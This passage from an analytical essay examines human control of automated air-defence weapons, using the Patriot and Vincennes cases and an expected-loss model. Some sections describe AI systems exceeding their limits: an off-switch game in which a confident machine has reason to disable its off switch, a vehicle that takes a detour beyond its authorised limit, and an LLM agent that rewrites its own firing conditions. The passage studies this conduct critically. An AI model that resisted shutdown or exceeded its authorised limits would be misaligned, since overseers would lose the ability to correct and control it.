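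Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and warnings about it did not reach the crews' training or procedures, so crews could keep believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and its board of inquiry criticised training that drilled routines instead of developing judgement. Hawley classes the result as automation bias, but warns against blaming the operators too heavily for trust that the Army had taught them.

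The same thing happened with newer warnings. According to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. Riggs saw such tracks himself at a headquarters there. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the television crew that they had nearly shot down an F/A-18.

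Hawley wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that a highly automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If the crew have no means or habit of questioning the software, its classification determines what they shoot at, and their supervision becomes mere permission. This is true even if the switch is in semi-automatic and they press the button every time. Hawley had argued for this conclusion since 1992 and so had a stake in it, but the Army's board and the RAF's board made much the same criticisms of the training.

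### USS Vincennes

The shooting-down of Iran Air Flight 655 is a reason not to conclude from the Patriot cases that the remedy is to give people more say. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, fired two missiles at the airliner, which had just taken off from Bandar Abbas. All 290 people on board died.

The ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that men in the control room nevertheless reported a hostile fighter descending towards them. The captain, who had these reports and knew that radio warnings had gone unanswered, authorised the launch. The inquiry attributed the false reports largely to stress and to the crew fitting the data to the attack they expected.

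Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of people rejecting a machine's correct identification. It may be more accurate to say that the machine supplied correct measurements and people misread them. There was no automatic engagement to override. The crew destroyed an airliner even though they had a few minutes to decide, a working sensor and full authority not to fire.

An automatic mode would not necessarily have spared the aircraft. As with the frigate's two permissions, the outcome would have depended on how narrow the conditions were.

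### The Red Sea in 2024 and Kuwait in 2026

Two recent incidents often appear beside the Patriot cases, although much less is publicly established about the role of automation in them.

On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both of the jet's crew ejected safely. Central Command acknowledged an apparent case of friendly fire, Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Houthi movement in Yemen had been firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the cruiser's group, and the cruiser's crew said this attack came earlier than they expected. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shoot-down, and a near miss, to many problems, some of them systemic. *Gettysburg* carries Aegis, which can wait for approval or launch by itself, depending on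 its settings. The presence of Aegis therefore does not show whether a person authorised the shot, and these facts do not justify calling the shoot-down a failure of automatic fire.

Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six aircrew survived.

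It is unclear whether an automated weapon shot down the three US F-15Es lost to friendly fire in Kuwait. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait* (2026) claimed a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot missile battery was responsible, and presented the incident as a warning about AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, which has a pilot. If they are right, the case has little to do with automated engagement. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* ("Three US F-15Es were destroyed by friendly fire"), reported in September that the US Congressional Research Service counts all three as friendly-fire losses. That classification does not show which weapon was used or how anyone decided to fire.

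### Whether practice has lowered the standard

In their 2021 study *Meaning-less Human Control*, the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examined 28 air-defence systems and accidents including the Patriot shoot-downs and Flight 655. They argue that decades of added automation have left operators with a minimal role in specific targeting decisions. Operators often don't understand how the system reaches its decisions, don't have an adequate picture of the situation, or don't have time to question what the system proposes.

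Armed forces have used these weapons for decades with little public debate. Bode and Watts's larger claim is that this has quietly established a norm under which a very limited human role counts as sufficient control. Diplomats then start from that low standard when they negotiate over future weapons.

Hawley's experience gives this some support. The US Defense Department has long required "positive human control" over automated air defences without clearly defining it. Hawley found that officials confidently declared the requirement met even when control amounted to little more than having a person at the console. Horowitz and Scharre's proposed standard may be another example, since it was drawn partly from existing practice and so could hardly have ruled out the defences that 30 countries own.

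It is harder to show that the standard has fallen, because that requires an earlier, higher standard for comparison. Crews of older air-defence missiles did more of the work by hand, but that does not show that governments considered such work a moral requirement. The US Army has also raised its standard for some targets. According to Brookings, its manual now allows Patriot crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, the operator may choose the mode, and crews typically use automatic. The stricter rule depends on how the software labels a track, so it would not have protected the Tornado, which the software had labelled an anti-radiation missile.

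### What a few accidents can prove

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the 2003 war. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent by Hawley's count. The number is accurate but is weak evidence of how often Patriot would make such errors elsewhere. Even if the engagements were independent, two in 11 would be compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). They probably weren't independent, because false tracks affected several batteries at once.

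The rate also depends on how many real missiles an enemy fires. Brookings cites a Defense Science Board count of nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. The two mistaken shoot-downs amount to about one per 20,500 sorties. A system could identify nearly every aircraft correctly and still have a high error rate per engagement, because it had so few real targets. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would still have killed three men but would have made up only 0.2 per cent of engagements.

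One well-investigated accident is enough to prove that an arrangement can fail in a certain way, no matter how many other engagements succeed. The Tornado accident proves that having a minute to decide does not guarantee a useful check. If Hawley's account is right, the F/A-18 accident also proves that an order which seems to keep a person in control can release an automatic shot.

A few accidents cannot show whether approval is safer than a veto, because nobody knows how many engagements took place in each mode or how difficult they were. They also cannot show how often supervisors stop wrong engagements, because when one is stopped there is no wreckage and usually no inquiry.

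Riggs describes two of these missing cases. On the night White died, the second F/A-18 also appeared as a missile on the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they were further back and had more time, so they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, Echo's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command centre and was authorised to shoot, but no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

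If each of those tracks would otherwise have led to a wrong engagement, people stopped 16 out of 18 (89 per cent), counting the two fatal engagements in the total. If Echo's refusal counts as a single decision, they stopped two out of four. Both figures rely on unnamed sources and on an assumption about what would have happened next. There was no electronic record to check them against because the battalion's recorders were out of order.

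## Comparing approval, veto and standing authorisation by expected loss

Neither the accidents nor a simple model can settle whether approval is safer than a veto, but a model can show which facts the answer depends on. The model below uses invented numbers to compare approval, veto and standing authorisation by expected loss, which is the harm from each possible mistake multiplied by its probability, added up over all the mistakes.

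### The model

A machine has chosen a target, and an officer may or may not have time to check it. The model uses six quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the target is wrong.
- *p* is the chance that the officer responds in time, which depends on the override window.
- *h* is the chance that an officer who has time stops a wrong engagement.
- *f* is the chance that an officer who has time stops a right one.
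- *W* is the cost of a wrong engagement.
- *M* is the cost of missing a real threat.

Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected loss per target is then:

| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Standing authorisation alone | *qW* |
| Veto | *q*(1 − *ph*)*W* + (1 − *q*)*pfM* |
| Case-by-case approval | *qp*(1 − *h*)*W* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*(1 − *f*))*M* |

Under standing authorisation alone, the weapon fires at everything that meets its conditions, so losses come only from wrong targets. Under a veto, a wrong engagement goes ahead unless the officer responds in time and also catches the mistake, which happens with probability *ph*. The officer may also stop a right engagement. Under case-by-case approval, a wrong engagement goes ahead only if the officer responds in time and approves it, but a real threat gets through whenever the officer is late or wrongly refuses.

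Suppose the machine is wrong three times in ten (*q* = 0.3), an officer with enough time catches 60 per cent of its mistakes (*h* = 0.6) and stops 1 per cent of its correct engagements (*f* = 0.01), and each error of either kind is a loss of 100.

| *p* | Standing authorisation | Veto | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14.4 | 18.4 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 21.4 | 41.4 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 28.3 | 64.3 |
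| 0 | 30 | 30 | 70 |

If the officer always has time, a veto and approval give the same result. When *p* is zero, a veto gives the same result as standing authorisation, while under approval the weapon never fires, so the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*M*, or 70.

Rearranging the formulas shows why. Call the expected loss on a target that the officer does check *C*, which is *q*(1 − *h*)*W* + (1 − *q*)*fM*, or 12.7 here. Then:

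veto = *pC* + (1 − *p*)*qW*

approval = *pC* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*M*

The term for checked targets is the same in both lines, so the officer's skill doesn't affect which of the two is better. The two differ only in what happens to targets that nobody checks in time. Approval is better if *qW* is greater than (1 − *q*)*M*, that is, if firing at every unchecked target would do more harm than firing at none.

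A veto improves on standing authorisation only if *qhW* is greater than (1 − *q*)*fM*, that is, if the harm the officer prevents exceeds the harm the officer causes. In the example, the two sides are 18 and 0.7, so the condition is met. The condition does not contain *p*, because more time lets a good officer prevent more harm but also lets a bad one cause more.

If the officer always responds in time but approves everything (*h* and *f* are both zero), the loss under approval is *qW*, the same as under standing authorisation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes this point about software agents in finance: if human approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings or the firm's policy indicate. It suggests testing reviewers with proposals that contain serious errors and blocking those proposals before they take effect. An air-defence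 unit could estimate *h* in the same way by inserting false tracks in an exercise.

### When the ranking changes

In the next table, *p* stays at 0.9, *h* at 0.6 and both losses at 100, while the error rates of the machine and the officer vary. The table also includes the option of leaving the weapon switched off.

| *q* | *f* | Standing authorisation | Veto | Approval | Never firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
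| 0.01 | 0.01 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 11.2 | 99 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | **14.4** | 18.4 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 30 | **26.4** | 30.4 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | **30** | 32.7 | 36.7 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 60 | 28.0 | **26.0** | 40 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 41.5 | 33.5 | **10** |

With *f* at 0.01, standing authorisation does best if fewer than about 1.6 per cent of the machine's targets are wrong. A veto does best from there to 50 per cent, and approval from 50 to about 71 per cent. Above about 71 per cent, the officer lets so many mistakes through that the force would do better without the weapon. If *q* stays at 0.3, a veto stops being useful once the officer rejects more than about 26 per cent of correct engagements.

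The width of a permission affects *q*. The frigate's narrow permission, described earlier, fitted almost nothing except missiles, so very few of its targets would be wrong, and standing authorisation might well be the best choice. The broad version also covered airliners and friendly helicopters. A commander can raise *q* from 1 to 60 per cent by widening the conditions, without any change to the software.

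The harm done by each kind of error matters just as much. An officer in an earlier example stopped 90 per cent of wrong engagements and 5 per cent of right ones when 10 targets in 1,000 were wrong. That officer's veto is worth having only if a wrong engagement is more than 5.5 times as harmful as a missed threat. This seems likely if the wrong engagement would destroy an airliner and the missed threat is a small drone heading for a warehouse. To prefer the more suspicious officer in that example, who stopped 95 per cent of wrong engagements and 20 per cent of right ones, a commander would have to think a wrong engagement more than 297 times as harmful as a missed threat.

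Patriot's record in 2003 shows how uncertain *q* can be even after a war. The official count of engagements suggests a *q* of 2 in 11, in which case approval would be better than a veto only if a wrong engagement did more than 4.5 times as much harm as a missed missile. Adding the 16 tracks that, by Riggs's account, crews declined to attack makes 18 wrong targets out of 27, and approval would then be better if a wrong engagement did more than half as much harm as a missed missile. Many people who would choose the veto on the official count would therefore choose approval on the longer one.

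A force does not have to use one arrangement for every target. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 tracks are clear cases, in which the machine is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and 100 are doubtful cases, in which it is wrong 60 per cent of the time. With the same officer and costs as in the table, the total losses are:

| Arrangement | Total loss over 1,000 tracks |
|---|---|
| Standing authorisation for all | 6,900 |
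| Veto for all | about 4,010 |
| Approval for all | about 12,630 |
| Standing authorisation for clear tracks, approval for doubtful ones | about 3,500 |

The mixed arrangement also cuts the officer's work by nine-tenths, which should raise *p*. The US Army applies a similar logic in its current rule, which lets Patriot crews use automatic mode against ballistic missiles but not against aircraft. When most aircraft in the sky are friendly, *q* is high for aircraft, and a ballistic missile may kill many people if nobody stops it.

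Designers of office software face a comparable problem. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) sums the cost of automatic decisions, the higher cost of passing a decision to a person, and a penalty for each automatic error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the possibility that unreviewed errors lead to further errors, and reviewing only some actions can then have the lowest total cost. In its example, the harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of a review, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The model is conceptual, and its numbers do not come from data.

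A mixed arrangement works only if the software can identify doubtful cases. Patriot's software did not classify the Tornado as doubtful, so a rule that sent only doubtful tracks to the crew might have let that engagement go ahead without them.

### Earlier models of the same choice

Engineers have compared people and machines this way for decades. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. The analyst estimates how likely a failure is, how often each would miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, and how much good or harm each correct or incorrect decision would do. The analyst then chooses the option with the better expected value.

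Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) point out that this criterion covers only the accuracy of decisions, though speed may also matter. They describe a related 1999 analysis by Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese risk engineer, that added a time window. One example is an engine failure just before an airliner reaches the speed at which the pilot can no longer safely abandon the take-off. In Inagaki's model, the machine took control when the human could not respond effectively within the window.

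In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, Inagaki (1995) had already challenged the principle that a human must always have the final say. Inagaki analysed how people's distrust of warnings and poor situational awareness affect the choice, and concluded that sticking to the principle is "not wise". In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) used probability theory to examine when a machine should take over authority on its own initiative.

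These results support automatic action in some emergencies, but they do not transfer directly to weapons. When an aircraft engine fails, automatic action protects the same people the pilot is trying to save. A weapon that fires in time may save a ship's crew by killing someone else, so the case for automatic fire also depends on *q* and *W*. If *W* is large enough, holding fire is better than automatic fire even when no person can respond in time.

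### What the model leaves out

The model treats *p* and *h* as separate numbers, but officers can often respond sooner by checking less. If an officer has a 10-second window and completes a full check in time in half of cases, the expected loss under a veto is 21.4. Halving the time spent on each check raises *p* to about 0.91. But if the hurried officer catches only 30 per cent of mistakes and wrongly stops 5 per cent of correct engagements, the expected loss rises to 25.0.

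Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that a person working with a chess computer can play better than the computer alone, but that in games with only 30 to 60 seconds per move, the person adds nothing and may introduce errors. He compares this to supervising a weapon during a mass missile attack.

Workload has a similar effect. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) models a machine that decides which of a batch of cases to pass to a person. The expected loss from the person's decisions depends on how many cases they receive. Passing on one more doubtful track may be a mistake if it makes the officer worse at judging the others.

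The officer's errors may also be related to the machine's. An average *h* of 0.6 could mean that the officer catches nearly every obvious mistake and none of the subtle ones. If better software removes the obvious mistakes, *q* falls, but so does *h*, because the remaining mistakes also fool people. Separate sources of information can help. Scharre describes a US gun system that protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. Its software marks no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft, and a person still verifies each target and checks for aircraft before authorising fire.

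Nobody can measure a small *q* very well, either. Scharre cites Richard Feynman, who found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a space shuttle anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving higher estimates than managers. Suppose experts disagreed as widely about a weapon's *q*. If a wrong engagement is ten times as bad as a missed threat, and *h* and *f* are 0.6 and 0.01, a veto is worth having when *q* is above about 1 in 600. Experts who put *q* at 1 in 100 would therefore want the veto, while those who put it at 1 in 100,000 would expect the threats missed because of it to outweigh the wrong engagements it prevented.

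People also disagree about *W* and *M* in ways that no test could resolve. A commander may give more weight to the crew's lives, while people living under the flight path will give more weight to their own. *W* also varies within a single class of mistake, because firing at a bird wastes an interceptor and firing at an airliner may kill hundreds. Some people reject the comparison altogether because they object to a machine choosing whom to kill, even if it kills fewer people by mistake.

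Another way to grade control is to add up scores, as Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) do for cyber weapons in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*. They give the ability to override a weight of 0.30 and the time available to intervene a weight of 0.10, with the rest for understanding, predicting and auditing the system. A weapon that scored zero on time and perfectly on everything else would get 0.90. The pass mark is 0.875 when the most civilian-looking target has an 85 per cent chance of being civilian, so the weapon would pass even though nobody could stop it before the damage was done. Nayak and colleagues recognise this weakness and require a separate check of each component, which the weapon would fail. The expected-loss model multiplies *p* and *h*, so a perfect override that always comes too late has no value.

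### When one mistake repeats

So far the model has counted each target separately. A fault in the software can also make a weapon repeat the same mistake until somebody notices and uses a system-level stop. The expected number of wrong engagements before then is:

firing rate × share of targets that are wrong × time to notice and stop

If a weapon fires six times a minute and half its targets are wrong, the expected number of wrong engagements is nine when the crew takes three minutes to stop it. Halving that time has the same effect as halving the error rate. If the weapon must return to case-by-case approval after four engagements, as under the frigate's narrow permission, the expected number falls to two.

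For any one engagement, a veto that the crew has no time to use is the same as standing authorisation, but a crew that is watching can still end a run of mistakes with a system-level stop. If nobody were watching and the weapon had enough ammunition, it would make 180 wrong engagements in an hour.

Scharre's report is largely about this kind of repeated failure. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the damage it could do between when it starts to malfunction and when a person can correct it. This depends on the type of weapon and target, the time until correction, the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition and the area the weapon can reach.

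He compares four weapons that could attack radars using the same sensor and software, with the same error rate. A homing missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long, and so has many more chances to find a wrong target, but it can destroy only one. A reusable drone that asks for approval before each attack gives people a chance to stop the attacks after a mistake. A drone that needs no approval could fire every missile it carries at wrong targets.

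Scharre concludes that a person who approves each engagement acts like a stock exchange's circuit breaker, which halts trading after a sudden fall in prices. To act this way, the person must learn about a mistake before approving the next shot. The hit on the Tornado did not by itself show the crew that their target was an aircraft. If a crew approves six shots a minute without checking and learns what it has hit only after three minutes, it will make the same nine mistakes as an automatic weapon.

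Armed forces also deploy many copies of the same weapon. Suppose that ten batteries each have a 1 per cent chance of developing a fault that causes nine wrong engagements. If the faults are independent, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one battery fails, and almost no chance that all ten do. If a shared software flaw causes the faults, there is a 1 per cent chance that all ten batteries fail, causing 90 wrong engagements. The expected number of wrong engagements is 0.9 in both cases, so expected loss does not distinguish between them, even though destroying 90 friendly aircraft in three minutes could lose a war.

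Scharre argues that people protect against such mass failures because thousands of different people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. He also thinks human control kept Patriot's errors from spreading. A day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, which suggests that the conditions for another mistake remained.

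The Patriot cases partly support Scharre. Alpha Battery's officers held fire on the second F/A-18, but two batteries and a command centre had just made the same mistake, which killed Lieutenant White. Shared training and equipment can make people's errors much more alike than his argument assumes.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an AI safety paper, models the same choice from the machine's side. It examines when a machine that could disable its own off switch would have a reason to leave it working.

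In the game, a machine's goal is to produce the best result for a human, but it is uncertain how good or bad a proposed action would be for her. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the machine off. The action has value *U*, and being off has value 0. For a weapon, *U* would be the advantage of firing over holding fire, so it would include the damage that an incoming missile would otherwise do.

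Suppose the target has a 0.9 probability of being a real threat, in which case *U* is 10, and a 0.1 probability of being a friendly aircraft, in which case *U* is −30. Firing immediately is worth 6 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30). If the human can recognise the friendly aircraft and will stop the attack, waiting raises the average to 9, a gain of 3, because the −30 becomes 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human always chooses correctly, the expected value of waiting is the average of max(*U*, 0), which is *U* when positive and 0 otherwise. This is never less than the value of acting immediately or switching off, and it is greater than both whenever the machine's estimate allows for both good and bad outcomes.

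The benefit comes from what the human knows. If she flipped a coin instead, waiting would be worth 3, half the value of firing immediately. Likewise, in the expected-loss model, an officer who stops right and wrong engagements equally often (*h* = *f*) cannot do better than the best fixed policy of always firing or never firing.

The officer from the earlier example catches 60 per cent of mistakes and wrongly stops 1 per cent of correct engagements (*f* = 0.01), so waiting gains 1.71 instead of 3. Stopping wrong attacks saves 1.8 on average (0.1 × 0.6 × 30), and stopping right ones loses 0.09 (0.9 × 0.01 × 10). These amounts are the two sides of the condition for a useful veto, so the models are consistent. If *f* rose to 0.2, the gain would disappear.

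Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a human who makes mistakes. When the machine's uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from waiting is:

*σ*² × (how strongly the human's choice responds to *U*) − |*μ*| × (chance that the human overrides the machine's best guess)

The gain is larger when the machine is more uncertain and the human responds more to the stakes. The subtracted term is the loss that overrides would cause if they were random. At one extreme, a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school should not give the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child's judgement is poor.

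In this version, the human mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake, which is too generous an assumption for air defence. The *Vincennes* crew made its mistake when the stakes were about as high as they could be.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reworks the game for other kinds of uncertainty and human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, and the machine uses it to estimate what she values. If she may make mistakes, the machine leaves its off switch working only if it remains uncertain about her values. A machine that is certain an attack is right is dangerous because, by its own calculation, it can only lose by waiting for someone who might wrongly stop the attack.

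No current air-defence weapon works this way. Patriot waits for approval because somebody selected semi-automatic mode. The game is more useful as advice to the people who choose the mode. They should ask what the officer might know that is missing from the software's data, such as the time a patrol is due back. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an off switch can be useful even if the machine's objective matches exactly what people want, because the human may have information that the machine lacks.

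Switching a system off can also be catastrophic. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the example of a system that runs a city's electricity grid and that one person can shut down. Many people could suffer or die if that person makes the wrong decision. An officer who can stop every interceptor protecting a city has similar power.

### What waiting costs

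In the original off-switch game, the human answers without delay. Against a missile, every second of waiting makes an interception less likely. If waiting has a cost *c*, it pays only if:

average of max(*U*, 0) − *c* ≥ max(average of *U*, 0)

In the example, the left side is 9 − *c* and the right side is 6, so waiting is worthwhile only if *c* is at most 3. Suppose each second of waiting adds 0.25 to *c*. A perfect officer would be worth waiting up to 12 seconds for, but the imperfect officer, whose checks gain 1.71, would be worth less than 7 seconds. A 10-second check would therefore be worthwhile only with the perfect officer.

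The game also assumes that the human always answers, so it does not show whether the weapon should fire if she doesn't. If the imperfect officer answers in time in 90 per cent of cases, and losses from delay are ignored, a veto reduces expected loss by about 1.5 compared with firing immediately, while approval reduces it by about 0.9. A veto does better here because the weapon still fires when she doesn't answer in time, and nine in ten of those targets are real threats.

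Waiting can also bring information from sources other than a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with such sources might have less reason to rely on the human. A weapon, for example, might get a clearer radar track or a delayed reply to its identification query. If the RAF's board of inquiry was right that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado, a delay might have saved the aircraft even if nobody at the console had noticed the mistake.

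## Whether permission given in advance can be meaningful control

A standing authorisation may sometimes do less harm than a veto, but whether anyone controlled the shots is a separate question. Lawyers, philosophers and soldiers disagree about it, and a single case illustrates most of their differences.

The frigate's captain switches on automatic defence at 02:00 under the narrow permission described earlier. For the next hour, the ship will fire at up to four low, fast objects that approach from the north-east and do not identify themselves as friendly. The captain knows the equipment well, and friendly aircraft have orders to stay out of that sector. An officer watches the display and can switch the system off, but attacks come too fast for the officer to stop any single shot.

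At 02:20 the ship destroys a missile, and at 02:40 it destroys a damaged friendly jet whose responder has failed. Nobody judged either object individually, and the captain had decided as much about one as about the other.

### Software that carries out human decisions

Tim McFarland, a researcher on law and warfare, would say that people controlled both shots. In *Autonomous weapon and human control*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, he argues that people write a weapon's software and that, unless the software malfunctions, it determines when the weapon attacks and how it responds to changes. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon is choosing a process that people defined earlier over a decision made live. The commander is not handing a decision to the weapon, because an inanimate object cannot make decisions in the way a person does. On this view, people control the weapon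 whether or not anyone is watching it. Contributors to the blog do not speak for the ICRC, whose own position is stricter.

This description is hard to fault, but it applies equally to the broad permission, under which the frigate would also shoot down airliners. McFarland's separate test for meaningful control requires people to take whatever human or technical measures are necessary to make the operation follow the commander's intent and all legal and ethical constraints. That may or may not require a person in or on the loop. Shooting down the missile passes this test easily. The captain did not intend to shoot down the jet, so whether that engagement passes depends on whether ordering aircraft out of the sector was a good enough precaution.

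One reader of the post asked whether a programmer's choices amount to a judgement that a particular object is a military target. The loss of the Tornado in 2003 shows why this matters. The programmers' choice of Patriot's criteria can accurately be called human control, but that is not very reassuring, because they knew nothing about the aircraft returning to Kuwait that night.

Another reader doubted that programmers could control a weapon that goes on learning. McFarland replied that developers would have to restrict what it could learn and verify the result as they would any other software. He acknowledged that nobody had fully settled whether developers must anticipate every change or only keep the weapon's behaviour within acceptable limits.

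In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, a summary of a 2022 article, McFarland argues that the people responsible for an attack must be able to intervene as much as their legal duties require. For this they need enough information about the attack and enough ability to affect the weapon as circumstances change. He treats control as a form of risk management, in which people watch for developments that make an unlawful result more likely. The risks include software that fails in situations its developers did not plan for, and a "runaway failure" that nobody can stop.

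He does not require a veto over every shot, since armed forces already use missiles that nobody can guide in flight and mines that nobody watches. The frigate would still need someone who could find out that the north-eastern sector was no longer clear and switch the system off. The later position is better because it specifies what a person must be able to do after giving permission.

### Control spread across an organisation

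The person who releases a weapon often knows little about the target. In *Autonomous weapons*, another 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, Merel Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot on a routine mission to bomb a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target and estimated the risk to civilians. The pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an aim point and a weather forecast, flies within range, and presses the release switch when a computer suggests the moment. The satellite-guided bomb then steers itself to the aim point. The pilot typically does not see the compound, gather intelligence about it or make a legal assessment.

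This pilot comes close to Article 36's example of someone who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indication. Ekelhof thinks it is arguable whether the pilot has meaningful control, because the pilot does expect a particular effect on a known target. Her main point is that looking only at the pilot is a mistake, because control is spread across everyone who sets objectives, approves targets, estimates damage and chooses weapons. She thinks it makes more sense to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions.

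That is a good reason not to expect the last person in the chain to do all the judging, but it helps the frigate's captain less than it might seem to. Somebody judged that particular compound before the pilot took off. The Navy's process approved only a class of objects for the frigate to attack, so no one at any stage judged the particular object that arrived at 02:40.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar objection to the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise enough control when planning an attack. They accept that this may work for targets that planners know about and can locate with reasonable certainty, but argue that it works badly for targets that turn up later, and for weapons that search an area for hours while civilians come and go.

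When control is spread over many people, it can also happen that nobody judges the target, even with a person at every stage. The Patriot director who ordered launchers to ready status in 2003 apparently expected someone else to decide whether to fire.

### Directives and a commander's intent

Devitt's advance control directive is meant to put more judgement into the permission itself. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content, including the authorised missions, assurances about the operating conditions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which function, safety procedures and records. On the frigate, a section on operating conditions would have stated the assumption missing from the captain's permission, that friendly aircraft were staying out of the north-east. The officer at the console would then have known that any report of a straying jet was a reason to switch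 off.

In medicine, misleading or insufficient information can undermine the validity of a patient's directive even if the patient signed it, and Devitt applies the same principle to commanders. To be morally responsible, they must decide freely, understand the circumstances and be capable of acting as they intend. If nobody had told the frigate's captain that responders often fail in damaged aircraft, the captain's consent to what followed would be open to doubt.

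Experience in medicine also gives reason for caution about permission given in advance. Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives are not linked to the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life, and it is extremely hard to discuss every possibility beforehand. Devitt replies that people can limit an autonomous system to a few functions, and that the system cannot depart from what they authorised.

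The frigate's software will apply the captain's conditions whether or not they still make sense. This makes the system more predictable, but it is also a weakness compared with a doctor, who may notice that an old directive no longer fits the patient. The captain's permission also affects anyone who flies into the sector, whereas a patient's directive covers only the patient's own body.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues go further in a 2026 paper also titled *Meaningful Human Command*. They would replace the language of control with that of mission command, a military practice in which a commander sets a mission's purpose and limits and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. They argue that there is little point in deploying an autonomous system and then supervising it too closely for it to act autonomously. Constant supervision also requires a radio link that an enemy can attack.

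Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a fictional robotic vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and asks the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle is also meant to contact the commander before adding more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander later approves this decision, and Hepworth and colleagues regard it as the kind of initiative a good subordinate would show.

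The example is much less convincing for a weapon. Suppose that a fifth object approaches the frigate at 02:50, after four engagements, and nobody can reach the captain. If the system treats its limit as the vehicle did, it will fire, because the captain's purpose was to protect the ship. The captain may be grateful if the object is a missile. But the limit helped make the permission narrow, and the system would exceed it just when no one could object. Human subordinates sometimes exceed their orders too, but they can explain themselves and face punishment. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, does not carry over to machines. They rely instead on the commander's confidence in a system that people have tested and certified.

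Davidovic's concern about agents built on large language models becomes more serious here. She describes an agent that receives an order to maintain air superiority over a sector, breaks it into smaller goals and reorders them whenever a new radar track appears. If the captain's permission were simply "protect the ship", such an agent would work out the conditions for firing, and might change them during the hour. A captain who writes the conditions in advance has time to think about them, but loses that advantage if a machine rewrites them later.

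### Why others want a person to judge each attack

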